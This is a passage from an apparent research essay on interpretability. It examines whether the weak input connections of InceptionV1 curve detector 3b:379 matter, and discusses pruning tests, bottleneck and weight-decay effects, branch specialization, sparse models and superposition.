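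Replacing the tail with its value on another image keeps its usual variation but disconnects it from the current image. The expected squared error is twice as large as when the tail is replaced with its average. This fits a result in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), where a language-model circuit scored lower with replacement values from other inputs than with averages. Similarly, the circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* passed a test based on averages more easily than they met even one condition of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that draws replacement values from other inputs.

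Replacing the inputs from the weak connections with their averages is the best way to test whether they carry useful information for the curve detector, because this keeps their constant contribution in place. Replacing them with zeros tests whether the neuron works with only the weights that remain. A neuron could pass one test but not the other.

### More than one set can be enough

A successful pruning test shows that the remaining connections are sufficient, though they may not be necessary. For example, if a neuron's response is $z$, and its strong channels contribute $0.6z$ on every image while its weak channels contribute $0.4z$, then either group alone correlates perfectly with the neuron. Someone who kept only the strong group might conclude that the weak group does nothing, although it supplies 40% of the response.

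Hadad and colleagues give an exact example with logic gates. Their toy network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components by exclusive or, written $\oplus$. One component computes $x_2$, which is also the network's final output. Two others compute $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and together they also give the correct answer, because

$$x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$$

The two sufficient sets have no component in common. The same network shows why a circuit can be larger than necessary even if removing any one part breaks it. Two components that both compute $x_1$ cancel each other, so removing either one makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. A procedure that deletes one connection at a time could therefore fail to remove such a pair. Correlated excitation and inhibition in a curve detector could cause a similar problem.

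Large networks can have alternative circuits too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for several circuits that could each choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. They penalized each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every example right but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. When the first circuit's connections were removed, the rest of the network scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though it contained all but 96 of the second circuit's connections. A failure after removal therefore doesn't rule out an alternative circuit among the remaining parts.

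The result may not apply to a single curve detector. GPT-2 has a vast number of routes through many layers, while 3b:379 has 256 nearby channels with fixed weights. A search through enough subsets may also find one that works by luck. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a commenter compares this to searching randomly shaped bits of metal until one can serve as a screw. Hamblin and colleagues' method is less likely to find a subset that works by luck because each score gives a single ranking with only 13 sizes to try.

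To test whether the strong connections are necessary, researchers remove them and keep the others. Removing almost anything may damage a network, so the test needs a control. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for groups of neurons that determine a vision transformer's choice of class, and averaged the scores over many group sizes. Removing the best groups it found caused a loss of 94%, but removing random groups caused a loss of 81%. Keeping only the chosen neurons preserved 61% of the behaviour, compared with 25% for random groups, a much clearer difference than removal showed.

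*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) found a clearer difference in convolutional networks. In ResNets, removing neurons inside its circuits lowered the relevant output by 8.67 percentage points, compared with 1.74 points for removing the same number of neurons outside them and 2.35 points for removing random neurons.

Even a random group may be the wrong comparison if removing it has a smaller effect on the network's total activity. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examined the block whose removal reduced a vision model's accuracy the most. Perturbations of the same size that carried none of the block's content reduced accuracy equally. The block seemed important largely because the network was fragile at that position. For a curve detector, a fair control would change its input as much as removing the strong channels does, without carrying their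 information about curves.

Researchers can also damage a network and then restore part of it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned 70% of a vision transformer's weights, and accuracy on American alligators, the class that suffered most, fell from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the weights in that class's circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. It also reversed 79% of the damage to the alligator's log-probability, while restoring circuits for other classes reversed 28%. Restoring any set of weights would probably have helped somewhat, but the difference is good evidence that the circuit was specific to alligators.

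### Curve neurons written by hand

Researchers can also test the importance of the strong connections by building a curve detector from them alone. *Curve Circuits* reports a test of this kind, in which hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes how his team reimplemented hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors, and used a small Python program to fill in the weights.

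The researchers copied the algorithm but not the trained values. They set every weight by a rule they understood, so the artificial network has no long tail of unexplained weights. Olah and colleagues write that the handwritten weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors.

The hand-written network's selective response to curves rules out one reason to doubt the circuit account. If the strong connections were only a minor part of the algorithm, a network built from them would probably not have responded this way. Writing the weights by hand is also harder than good pruning in one respect, because it requires a rule for each kernel, whereas a program can find 20 useful kernels without anyone understanding them.

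The weak connections in InceptionV1 may still matter, even if a hand-built detector works without them. The researchers could choose their own weights, so they could make up for anything those connections contribute in the original, such as extra excitation or a lower threshold. Drawn curves are also a poor test of channels that respond to texture or colour, because many of those channels may be inactive on a plain drawing but active on a photograph. Two detectors could therefore respond the same way to every drawn curve but differently to a patch of fur.

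The same talk includes a test of necessity in another part of InceptionV1. Removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right. A similar test on the inputs of 3b:379 would remove early curve detectors in one orientation and check which curves the neuron no longer responds to.

### Circuits for whole categories

Three later projects from the same laboratory extended Hamblin and colleagues' method from filters to AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) introduced circuit substitution accuracy. They take one category's output from the pruned circuit and all the others from the full network, then measure how well the network recognizes that category. This avoids some problems of correlation because it is sensitive to the output's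 scale. A pruned unit with the wrong scale may lose to other categories or beat them too often.

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) scored connections by activation times gradient, averaged over a few images, and deleted the lowest-scoring ones until accuracy fell too far. They measured accuracy as the rate of correct recognitions minus the rate of false alarms. They had to fit a new bias for each pruned unit because deletion could shift its overall activation, a problem that correlation would have hidden.

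| Study | Connections kept | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Andrade and colleagues (2025) | 5.0% (median) | 85% of the full network's |
| The same study, at its best size | 13.3% (median) | 188% of the full network's (median) |
| Andrade and Konkle | Roughly half | 90.9% of the full network's |
| Andrade and colleagues (2026) | 6% | 2% more accurate |

The size of a circuit evidently depends on the method used to extract it. In vision transformers, the method in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) produced circuits about ten times sparser than comparably accurate ones from the strongest rival method. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), circuits for ImageNet classes were 52% smaller than the baseline's and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for the baseline. A better method may find a smaller circuit, so a published circuit size is an upper limit on what the function requires.

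The 188% result is the most informative about the long tail of weak connections, because accuracy would have stayed the same if the deleted connections had done nothing. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. Removing that inhibition could help with one category while making the network worse overall. A pruned circuit that performs better than the original is a poor copy of it, even though many accuracy tests would count it as a success.

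Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, accounted for this problem by pruning positive and negative connections separately. Together with a new way of dividing the pruning between layers, this gave smaller and more consistent circuits. The circuits kept about 93% of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth. This broad use of early layers is compatible with a single curve detector relying on a few channels, because a category may need nearly all the edge and curve features even if each has only a few strong inputs.

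### A test for 3b:379

No published test seems to have removed the long tail of weak connections from 3b:379 and measured the effect on its responses. The test would be fairly simple to run. A researcher would rank the 256 channels of mixed3a, keep the top $k$, replace the others and record the neuron's response, for every $k$ from 1 to 256. The calculation should run through the actual bottleneck and its ReLU instead of subtracting expanded weights. With 2,000 images, each ranking would take about half a million passes through the first few layers of a small network.

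*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that removing whole components gave different results from removing single connections. For 3b:379, the two methods would give the same result. No other neuron in mixed3b feeds it, so replacing a mixed3a channel everywhere affects it only through the direct connection between them.

The method used to rank the channels matters more. Kernel norm, activation-scaled weight and ActGrad could each produce a different top 20, and a fourth method could rank excitatory and inhibitory channels separately. If it takes the top 60 channels by weight magnitude to match the top 20 by ActGrad, the neuron depends on few channels, but weight magnitude is a poor guide to which ones. The test should be run three times, with the replaced channels set to their average values, to their values from another image, and to zero.

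Correlation should give way to a measure that penalizes changes of scale and offset, such as

$$Q = 1 - \frac{E\big[(a-\hat a)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

where $a$ is the original activation and $\hat a$ the one after pruning. A perfect copy has a $Q$ of 1, and a constant guess at the average has a $Q$ of 0. But $Q$ also gives little weight to rare images. In the example with two clear curves, halving their responses would still leave it at 0.985. The researcher should therefore report the error separately for each band of activation, as Cammarata did when he sampled images for labelling, and count how often the pruned neuron fires where the original was silent.

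The test should include photographs and drawn curves, along with straight lines, corners, opposing curves, and curves on coloured or textured backgrounds. Hadad and colleagues warn that a circuit can match a network on a set of test images but stop matching it after tiny changes to them. The test should therefore also include slightly altered copies of the same images, since barely perceptible changes can shift 3b:379's activation by several standard deviations.

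The reverse test would replace the top $k$ channels and keep the tail. Random groups of $k$ channels would provide one control, and changes of the same size without information about curves would provide another. The combination of results would show what the tail does:

| Result | Most likely role of the tail |
|---|---|
| The top channels suffice with averages but not with zeros | It mainly supplies a constant input |
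| They suffice for drawn curves but not for photographs | It adjusts the response to texture, colour or other context |
| They preserve strong responses but the neuron fires at other shapes | It supplies inhibition that keeps the neuron selective |
| The tail alone still prefers curves in the right orientation | It carries a second version of the curve signal |
| The top channels suffice everywhere and the tail alone has no preference | It contributes little to detecting curves |

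Several of these could be true at once, and which ones are true might vary among the ten curve detectors. Running the test on all ten would also show whether the four with the cleanest weights depend less on their weak connections than the other six do.

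## What architecture and training contribute

The geometry of curves helps explain why 3b:379 relies on a small group of channels. But its weights also depend on factors unrelated to curves, such as the bottleneck it shares with its neighbours and any penalty on large weights during training. Either could change how concentrated the weights look. Some of these effects can be derived with algebra, but others have to be tested by comparing networks.

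### Thirty-two mixtures for 96 neurons

At each image position, the bottleneck of the 5 by 5 branch takes the 256 activations of mixed3a, written as a list $\mathbf a$, and computes

$$\mathbf h = \max(0,\; U\mathbf a + \mathbf b)$$

where $U$ has 32 rows and 256 columns. All 96 neurons in the branch read $\mathbf h$ and get nothing else from mixed3a. If a change $\mathbf d$ in the activations satisfies $U\mathbf d = 0$, none of them can detect it. Such changes fill a space of at least $256 - 32 = 224$ dimensions.

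The expanded weights have the same limit. With 25 kernel positions for each of the 96 neurons, there are 2,400 rows of 256 expanded weights:

$$\underset{2400\times 256}{\tilde W} \;=\; \underset{2400\times 32}{V}\;\;\underset{32\times 256}{U}$$

Every row of $\tilde W$ is a weighted sum of the same 32 rows of $U$. This saves a lot of computation, because the two matrices hold 84,992 weights, while a direct 5 by 5 convolution would need 614,400.

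The bottleneck doesn't force the weights to concentrate on a few channels, and it can even prevent them from doing so. Let $P$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the rows of $U$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest share of squared weight that any neuron in the branch can give to channel $c$ is the diagonal entry $P_{cc}$, and

$$\sum_{c=1}^{256} P_{cc} = 32$$

if the 32 rows are independent. The average limit is therefore one eighth. A bottleneck that treated all channels alike would stop every neuron from giving more than an eighth of its squared weight to any single channel, however useful that channel was. Groups have a limit too. If the rows of $U$ were random, a neuron could give at most about 36% of its squared weight to a particular group of 20 channels chosen in advance. If early curve detectors and line detectors hold much more than that, training must have shaped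 the bottleneck to favour them.

The bottleneck can also create small weights that serve no function. Suppose one bottleneck channel takes input from an early curve detector with a weight of 1 and from a green detector with a weight of 0.2. If a later curve detector takes input from this bottleneck channel with a weight of 0.5, its expanded weights are 0.5 on the early curve detector and 0.1 on the green detector. It can cancel the 0.1 only by using another bottleneck channel, which adds input from other early channels.

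A neuron has 32 adjustable weights at each kernel position. Unless $U$ has a special structure, at most 31 of the 256 expanded weights there can be zero without all of them being zero, so at least 225 remain. The long tail in 3b:379 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the tail has a function. These weights can still affect the neuron. In the example, green regions would excite it slightly whether or not that helped the network.

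### What a penalty on weights favours

Weight decay is a common addition to training that penalizes the sum of the squared weights, also called an L2 penalty. Suppose $n$ upstream channels always have identical activations. The neuron's input depends only on the total of their weights, $t$, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2 = \frac{t^2}{n} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(w_i - \frac{t}{n}\right)^2$$

The penalty is smallest when the last sum is zero, so that each copy has a weight of $t/n$. If mixed3a contained five identical detectors for upward curves, weight decay would divide the weight equally among them. Strong concentration of weight in a few channels of a network trained with weight decay therefore suggests that those channels carry information the others don't.

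Other penalties treat copies differently. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, and an L0 penalty counts the weights that are not zero.

| Penalty | All of $t$ on one copy | $t/n$ on each of $n$ copies |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | $t^2$ | $t^2/n$ |
| L1 | $\lvert t\rvert$ | $\lvert t\rvert$ |
| L0 | 1 | $n$ |

An L1 penalty is the same whether the weight is spread across equally active copies of a channel or placed on just one. If one copy fires more strongly than the others, minimizing the L1 penalty puts all the weight on that copy. Minimizing an L2 penalty instead weights each copy in proportion to its strength. If one of two copies is twice as active as the other, it gets twice the weight and contributes 80% of the input.

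Real channels are more often similar than identical, and weight decay gives small weights to channels that merely resemble a useful one. Suppose a neuron's ideal input is exactly the activity of channel A, and channel B has a correlation of $\rho$ with A. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Minimizing the average squared error plus $\lambda(w_A^2 + w_B^2)$ gives

$$w_B = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2 - \rho^2}$$

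| Strength of penalty, with $\rho = 0.9$ | $w_A$ | $w_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Channel B adds no information, but once there is a penalty, it gets a weight with the same sign as its correlation with A. With many channels like B, this could produce a tail of small weights that add up instead of cancelling. Neighbouring early curve detectors probably resemble each other in this way, so weight decay may spread some weight from the best-matching detector to those beside it.

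The penalties also affect small weights differently. L2 pulls on a weight in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight approaches zero, while L1 pulls equally hard on weights of every size. For example, suppose two uncorrelated channels of equal variance have best weights of 1 and 0.05 without a penalty. With an illustrative $\lambda$ of 0.1 for both penalties, L2 shrinks the weights to 0.91 and 0.045, leaving their ratio unchanged. L1 reduces them to 0.95 and exactly zero. A network can therefore keep thousands of small weights under ordinary weight decay that would be removed by an L1 penalty, such as the one used to thin out AlexNet in Hamblin and colleagues' pruning study.

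In the 5 by 5 branch, weight decay would act on $U$ and $V$ separately, not on the expanded weights. The result for identical channels still holds, because the copies enter through $U$, where only the sum of their weights affects the output. But if we ignore the ReLU, the smallest possible value of half the sum of the squared entries of $U$ and $V$ is the sum of the singular values of $\tilde W$. Weight decay on a bottleneck therefore favours a small number of independent mixtures of channels, but each mixture may involve many channels, so the connections are not necessarily sparse by channel.

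A short calculation shows why weight decay favours equal incoming and outgoing norms. If a channel's norms are $p$ and $q$, rescaling them by $\alpha$ and $1/\alpha$ changes the penalty to

$$\alpha^2 p^2 + \frac{q^2}{\alpha^2}$$

which is smallest when $\alpha^2 = q/p$. Both norms then equal $\sqrt{pq}$. Without weight decay, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the initial difference between the two squared norms, so part of a channel's scale is left over from its random starting weights. Weight decay gradually removes that difference. It makes large weights somewhat easier to interpret, although the balance covers a mixed3a channel's connections to all four branches and doesn't fix the size of its weight to one curve detector.

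How much this applies to 3b:379 depends on how strong the penalty was during InceptionV1's training. With no penalty, identical channels would receive identical gradients, so the differences between their starting weights would persist. One of five copies could then have a larger weight than the rest by chance.

### Why curve detectors share a branch

All 30 curve-related units of mixed3b are in its 5 by 5 branch. The chance of this happening under random placement is less than 1 in $10^{20}$, according to *Branch Specialization*. The 5 by 5 branch of mixed3a has only 32 of that layer's 256 neurons, but it contains all nine of the layer's detectors for colour as opposed to black and white.

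These odds rule out random placement, but the larger kernel may still have an advantage. Neighbouring positions in mixed3a lie 8 pixels apart in the image, so a 5 by 5 kernel spans 32 pixels and a 3 by 3 kernel spans 16. On a curve with a radius of 60 pixels, the tangent turns by about 31 degrees over 32 pixels and 15 degrees over 16, so the larger kernel gets much better evidence of curvature. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this confound, but reply that mixed3a's 5 by 5 branch has no curve features and mixed3b's has no colour features, even though the two layers have fairly similar features overall. Kernel size therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have determined which branch of mixed3b the curve features formed in.

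The researchers' own explanation, which they offer as an intuition and not a tested result, is a feedback loop during training. The early part of a branch learns features that are useful to the later part, and the later part learns features it can build from them. In mixed3b, once the 32 mixtures carry information about tangents, another curve detector becomes easier to learn, and with more curve detectors, training pushes the bottleneck more strongly to carry that information. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) goes further, with experiments and a mathematical account of how gradient descent produces specialization. It concerns image-generating networks, whose branches separated features such as fur, whiskers and spots.

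A loop of this kind could make the inputs of 3b:379 more concentrated than its own task requires. The branch also has many boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which share components with curves. If a certain colour channel is useful to few neurons in the branch, training is unlikely to give it much room in $U$, and its limit $P_{cc}$ may be low. All 96 neurons would then have small weights on that channel, including any that could have used it. Calculating $P_{cc}$ for the 256 channels would show how much of the concentration comes from this shared selection.

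There is some evidence that networks separate features by type even without branches. Voss and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, and calculated their singular vectors. These show the main ways that neurons differ in their connections. The largest difference was between colour and black-and-white neurons, and the second appeared to be between neurons for fine and coarse detail. When they split the first layer of a small network into four branches, the branches specialized by both colour and detail.

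This result suggests that branches mostly reinforce a division that arises from the images and the task, and that a curve detector would have fairly weak connections to colour channels even in an unbranched network. However, the analysis covered only the first two layers, and it shows which division was largest but not how weak the connections across it were.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found looser specialization in later layers, from mixed4a to mixed4e. The study used k-sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a combination of $k$ features from a larger learned set. Here $k$ was 32, and the set was 16 times as large as the layer. The 5 by 5 branches after mixed4a were mostly associated with animals, including features for animals facing or standing to one side in mixed4b and mixed4c.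 Colour features in mixed4d relied largely on the 1 by 1 branch.

One animal feature in mixed4c had about 40% of its norm in the 5 by 5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, or 12.5%. Bozoukov doesn't specify whether the 40% is a share of the norm or of the squared norm. A random direction would have about 12.5% of its squared norm in the branch, so a 40% share of the squared norm would suggest strong specialization. If the figure is a ratio of the norms themselves, a random direction would have a ratio of about $\sqrt{0.125}$, or 35%, and 40% is barely above chance. Bozoukov presents examples, not a full survey, and doesn't cover mixed3b, so the study adds little to the evidence about the curve branch.

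### Networks trained to be sparse

Researchers can also force a network to use few connections. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training, and the sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in a thousand. At that density, a curve detector with 6,400 expanded weights would keep only about six nonzero. Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth approximation to the L0 penalty, but it gave slightly higher loss than zeroing the smallest weights at every level of sparsity.

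To compare these models with ordinary ones, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a target loss, replacing everything else with its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with a similar loss in training. One circuit, for closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark, had 9 connections. The two neurons and two attention channels at its centre had a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in this sparse model, most of their connections weren't part of the circuit.

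The results show that a network can do some tasks with very few connections, but not that an ordinary network does so. The training procedure guaranteed that the weights would be sparse. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* presents this guarantee as the method's big advantage and the large amount of computation needed for training as its drawback. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. An ordinary network can spread a computation over many weak connections, and the 16-fold difference in circuit size suggests that the ordinary model did.

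Sparse and ordinary models may still use similar algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that the two types tend to predict the same words and symbols poorly, about as consistently as two ordinary models trained from different random starts. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between their activations. When they changed a channel for the type of quote mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. The ordinary model must therefore represent the quote type in a form the maps can reach, but it may compute that form from hundreds of small weights. The researchers consider the similarity between the two models' circuits not yet established.

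Even the small circuits may be misleading. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, though on one of three tasks this held for only two of the sparse models. The paper then used the pruning method to search for a circuit that completes a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Although this task makes no sense, the method found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The problem lies in the search for circuits and doesn't count against sparse training itself.

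Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) make a more direct comparison, using individual weights, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They removed one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. A rule passed if restoring the weight recovered at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and if the rule applied to no more than half the text. They counted a weight as robustly interpretable if its rule reliably passed on ten new samples of text.

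| Model | Nonzero weights with a robust interpretation |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. The gap also persists among weights with similar effects on performance, so ordinary models having fewer influential weights doesn't fully explain it. Findings about a sparse network's weights therefore don't carry over to an ordinary network without separate evidence. The low figures for ordinary language models don't carry over to 3b:379 either, since its strongest kernels form recognizable arcs.

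### Curve detectors in other networks

If the task rather than the architecture produces curve detectors, they should appear in networks with different designs. Olah and colleagues show examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and report that curve detectors also formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. VGG19 has neither Inception's branches nor its bottlenecks, so a network can learn curve detectors without them.

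Curve features also appear in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes curve features in the second layer of one such model. Sparse autoencoders recovered them as directions in the layer's activity, not as single neurons. Each feature responded to curves at a particular angle, and together the features covered the full circle, much as InceptionV1's curve detectors do.

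These comparisons concern what the detectors respond to. Detectors in two networks could respond to the same curves even if one relied on 20 strong input channels and the other on 200 weaker ones. Olah and colleagues describe their evidence across models as anecdotal and write that establishing analogous circuits would require finding the same weight structure in each model. They don't compare how concentrated the detectors' inputs are, and the vision transformer's response curves can't show this.

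VGG19 would be a good first test of whether the bottleneck causes the concentration in InceptionV1. Its kernels connect one layer directly to the next, so its weights can be studied without multiplying across a bottleneck or ignoring a ReLU. If its curve detectors also had a few dominant inputs, compared with random 3 by 3 kernels, the bottleneck could hardly explain the concentration in InceptionV1. If they had similar dominant inputs but much smaller weights from the remaining channels, many of the small weights into 3b:379 would probably be side effects of mixing 256 channels into 32.

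## Whether single channels are the right units to count

Counting the upstream channels of 3b:379 assumes that each channel of mixed3a carries one meaningful signal, but nothing in training requires this. If the layer represents a feature as a pattern across several channels, the number of channels with large weights can differ a good deal from the number of features that drive the neuron.

### Two features in three channels

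Suppose a layer has three channels, A, B and C. A curve produces activations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0 in them, and a patch of fur produces 0, 0.6 and 0.8. We can write each feature as a direction:

$$d_{\text{curve}} = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0) \qquad d_{\text{fur}} = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$$

Channel B is polysemantic because it responds to both features. Their directions overlap, with a dot product of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Three channels can represent two features at right angles, but a layer in superposition has more features than channels, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

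Now suppose a later neuron should respond to curves and ignore fur. The simplest choice is to give it the weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which match the curve's direction. A curve then adds $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$ to its input, but fur adds 0.36. In general, a neuron with weights $w_c$ has a weight on feature $f$ of

$$v_f = \sum_c w_c\, d_{f,c}$$

The neuron therefore has a weight of 0.36 on fur that serves no purpose. It exists only because the two features share channel B.

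Training could remove this weight by changing the channel weights to 0.92, 0.44 and −0.33. A curve would still add 1, and fur would add nothing. But the neuron's single connection to the curve feature would then require three channel weights, one of which is inhibitory and comes from a channel that never responds to curves.

| What the neuron responds to | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
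| Curves, with some response to fur | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Curves only | 0.92 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Curves and fur | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Curves, with inhibition from fur | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The last two rows show how a channel weight can combine two connections. When curves and fur both excite the neuron, channel B has the largest weight, and each feature contributes half of it. When fur inhibits the neuron instead, the two contributions cancel, and channel B drops to the bottom of the ranking even though it still helps represent both features.

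The mismatch can be much larger in a wide layer. If a feature is spread evenly over 25 channels, a neuron that reads only this feature has 25 equal weights of 0.2, so its effective number of channels is 25 even though it is connected to only one feature.

### Curve features between the neurons

Sparse autoencoders, which Bozoukov used to study branches, can recover features that are spread over several channels. Some versions use a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any one input, instead of fixing how many are active. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied this method to the network's five early layers. For mixed3b it covered only the 5 by 5 branch, with eight times as many features as channels (768 for 96).

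Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors when tested on drawn curves. Others responded most strongly at orientations between those detectors, where no neuron's response peaked, so a survey of single neurons would miss them.

The autoencoder also split some polysemantic neurons. Channel 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The three features with the largest weights on it were one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Two more autoencoders were trained with stronger penalties to test whether the third feature was a failure of the first autoencoder. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the idea that channel 359 mixes two curve features, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on the penalty. Channel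 376, which detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, similarly split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one in the same orientation.

A count of the channels that feed 3b:379 could be too high if five channels of mixed3a jointly represent one early curve feature, or too low if one channel combines an early curve with a line at another angle. The study presents examples and doesn't measure the weights from features in mixed3a to features in mixed3b, so it can't show which error is larger.

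Features also span branches. In later autoencoders trained on all of mixed3b, even the most specialized feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on neurons in the 5 by 5 branch. Curve features were among the most specialized, which is consistent with curve neurons being grouped in that branch. But the part of a curve feature outside the branch gets its input through other kernels, so a complete account of the weights into 3b:379 would still leave out some of the connections that build the feature.

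### One circle or ten detectors

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, which may be a poor fit for something that varies continuously. Curves can have any orientation around a full circle, so an autoencoder has to cover the circle with separate features, and no particular number of features is the natural choice.

*Structuring Sparsity* proposes grouping directions into blocks. A block-sparse featurizer keeps the few blocks with the strongest total activity, sets the others to zero, and lets every direction within the active blocks vary freely. The strength of a block shows how strongly a feature is present, and the position within it shows which version is present. In a synthetic test with 128 known features, half of them curved shapes such as circles and spheres, these models recovered 93% to 97% of each feature's variance on average, compared with about 53% for an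 ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test's design favours blocks, since the data were built from low-dimensional shapes, but it shows how an ordinary autoencoder can break up a continuous feature when one exists.

On InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for drawn curves in every orientation. The researchers conclude that the neurons and the earlier autoencoder features are fragments of one continuous object. If so, the number of dominant channels partly reflects how finely the network divides the circle. Take early curve detectors at equal intervals, with one aligned to the later neuron, and count those within 30 degrees of its orientation or of the opposite one:

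| Early curve detectors around the circle | Matching | Opposing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, at 60-degree intervals | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12, at 30-degree intervals | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 24, at 15-degree intervals | 5 | 5 | 10 |

All three networks could compute almost the same response to curves, but one has five times as many strong inputs as another.

The curve block, however, has 16 dimensions. When a drawn curve was turned through a full circle, the first three harmonics of the block's activity accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Each harmonic occupies a plane, and if the variance is evenly divided within each plane, the participation ratio is about five. The block therefore replaces ten neurons with something like five effective dimensions, a much smaller reduction than ten to one.

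It is also unclear whether the network itself treats curves as one object. The researchers tested whether the higher harmonics were an artefact by replacing everything beyond the first harmonic with noise of equal strength and running it through the same block. The second and third harmonics then held only 0.04% each, so the real ones must come from the network. But ordinary separate detectors also produce higher harmonics. Suppose each neuron $k$ has the same response curve $h(\theta - \theta_k)$, centred on its own orientation. The variance that the whole family has in harmonic $n$ is proportional to the squared size of the $n$th Fourier coefficient of $h$. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ radians, this is

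$$|\hat h_n|^2 \propto e^{-n^2\sigma^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the result comes close to the network's raw response to curves:

| Harmonic | Network's raw response | Recovered block | Separate bell-shaped detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6% | 58.9% | 43% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 18.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 12.0% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7% |

I chose the width to give a close match, so the match doesn't test either account. But it shows that we can't tell from the harmonics alone whether there is one continuous object or a set of detectors with overlapping responses. A block with 16 dimensions also has room for all ten curve neurons at once.

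The strongest support for a single object would be later neurons that read one harmonic directly. *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that the neurons whose responses repeat every 180 degrees read the second harmonic this way, but does not test this separately. The suggestion is mathematically sound, because a response that repeats every 180 degrees contains only even harmonics. However, a neuron could also have this pattern because it responds mainly to straight lines, which look the same after a 180-degree rotation.

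*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) provides a partial check. A group crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses the activations for one image to predict those for 16 rotations of the image and their mirror images, so each learned feature records how it changes with rotation. In mixed3b, the curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also matched itself after half a turn. Gorton shows three examples and doesn't examine the neurons in question, but the result makes lines a serious alternative explanation.

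The count depends on which account is used. A neuron that responds to two opposite curves gives a single reading of a continuous object under one account, and represents two features in superposition under the other.

### Weights that arise from overlap

Even with the correct features, the connections between them can look denser than the computation is. The weight of 0.36 on fur in the three-channel example is an interference weight. In a 2025 note on such weights, Olah and colleagues studied them in a small model that compresses a list of features $\mathbf x$ and then tries to recover it:

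$$\mathbf h = W\mathbf x \qquad \mathbf x' = \max(0,\; W^\top \mathbf h + \mathbf b)$$

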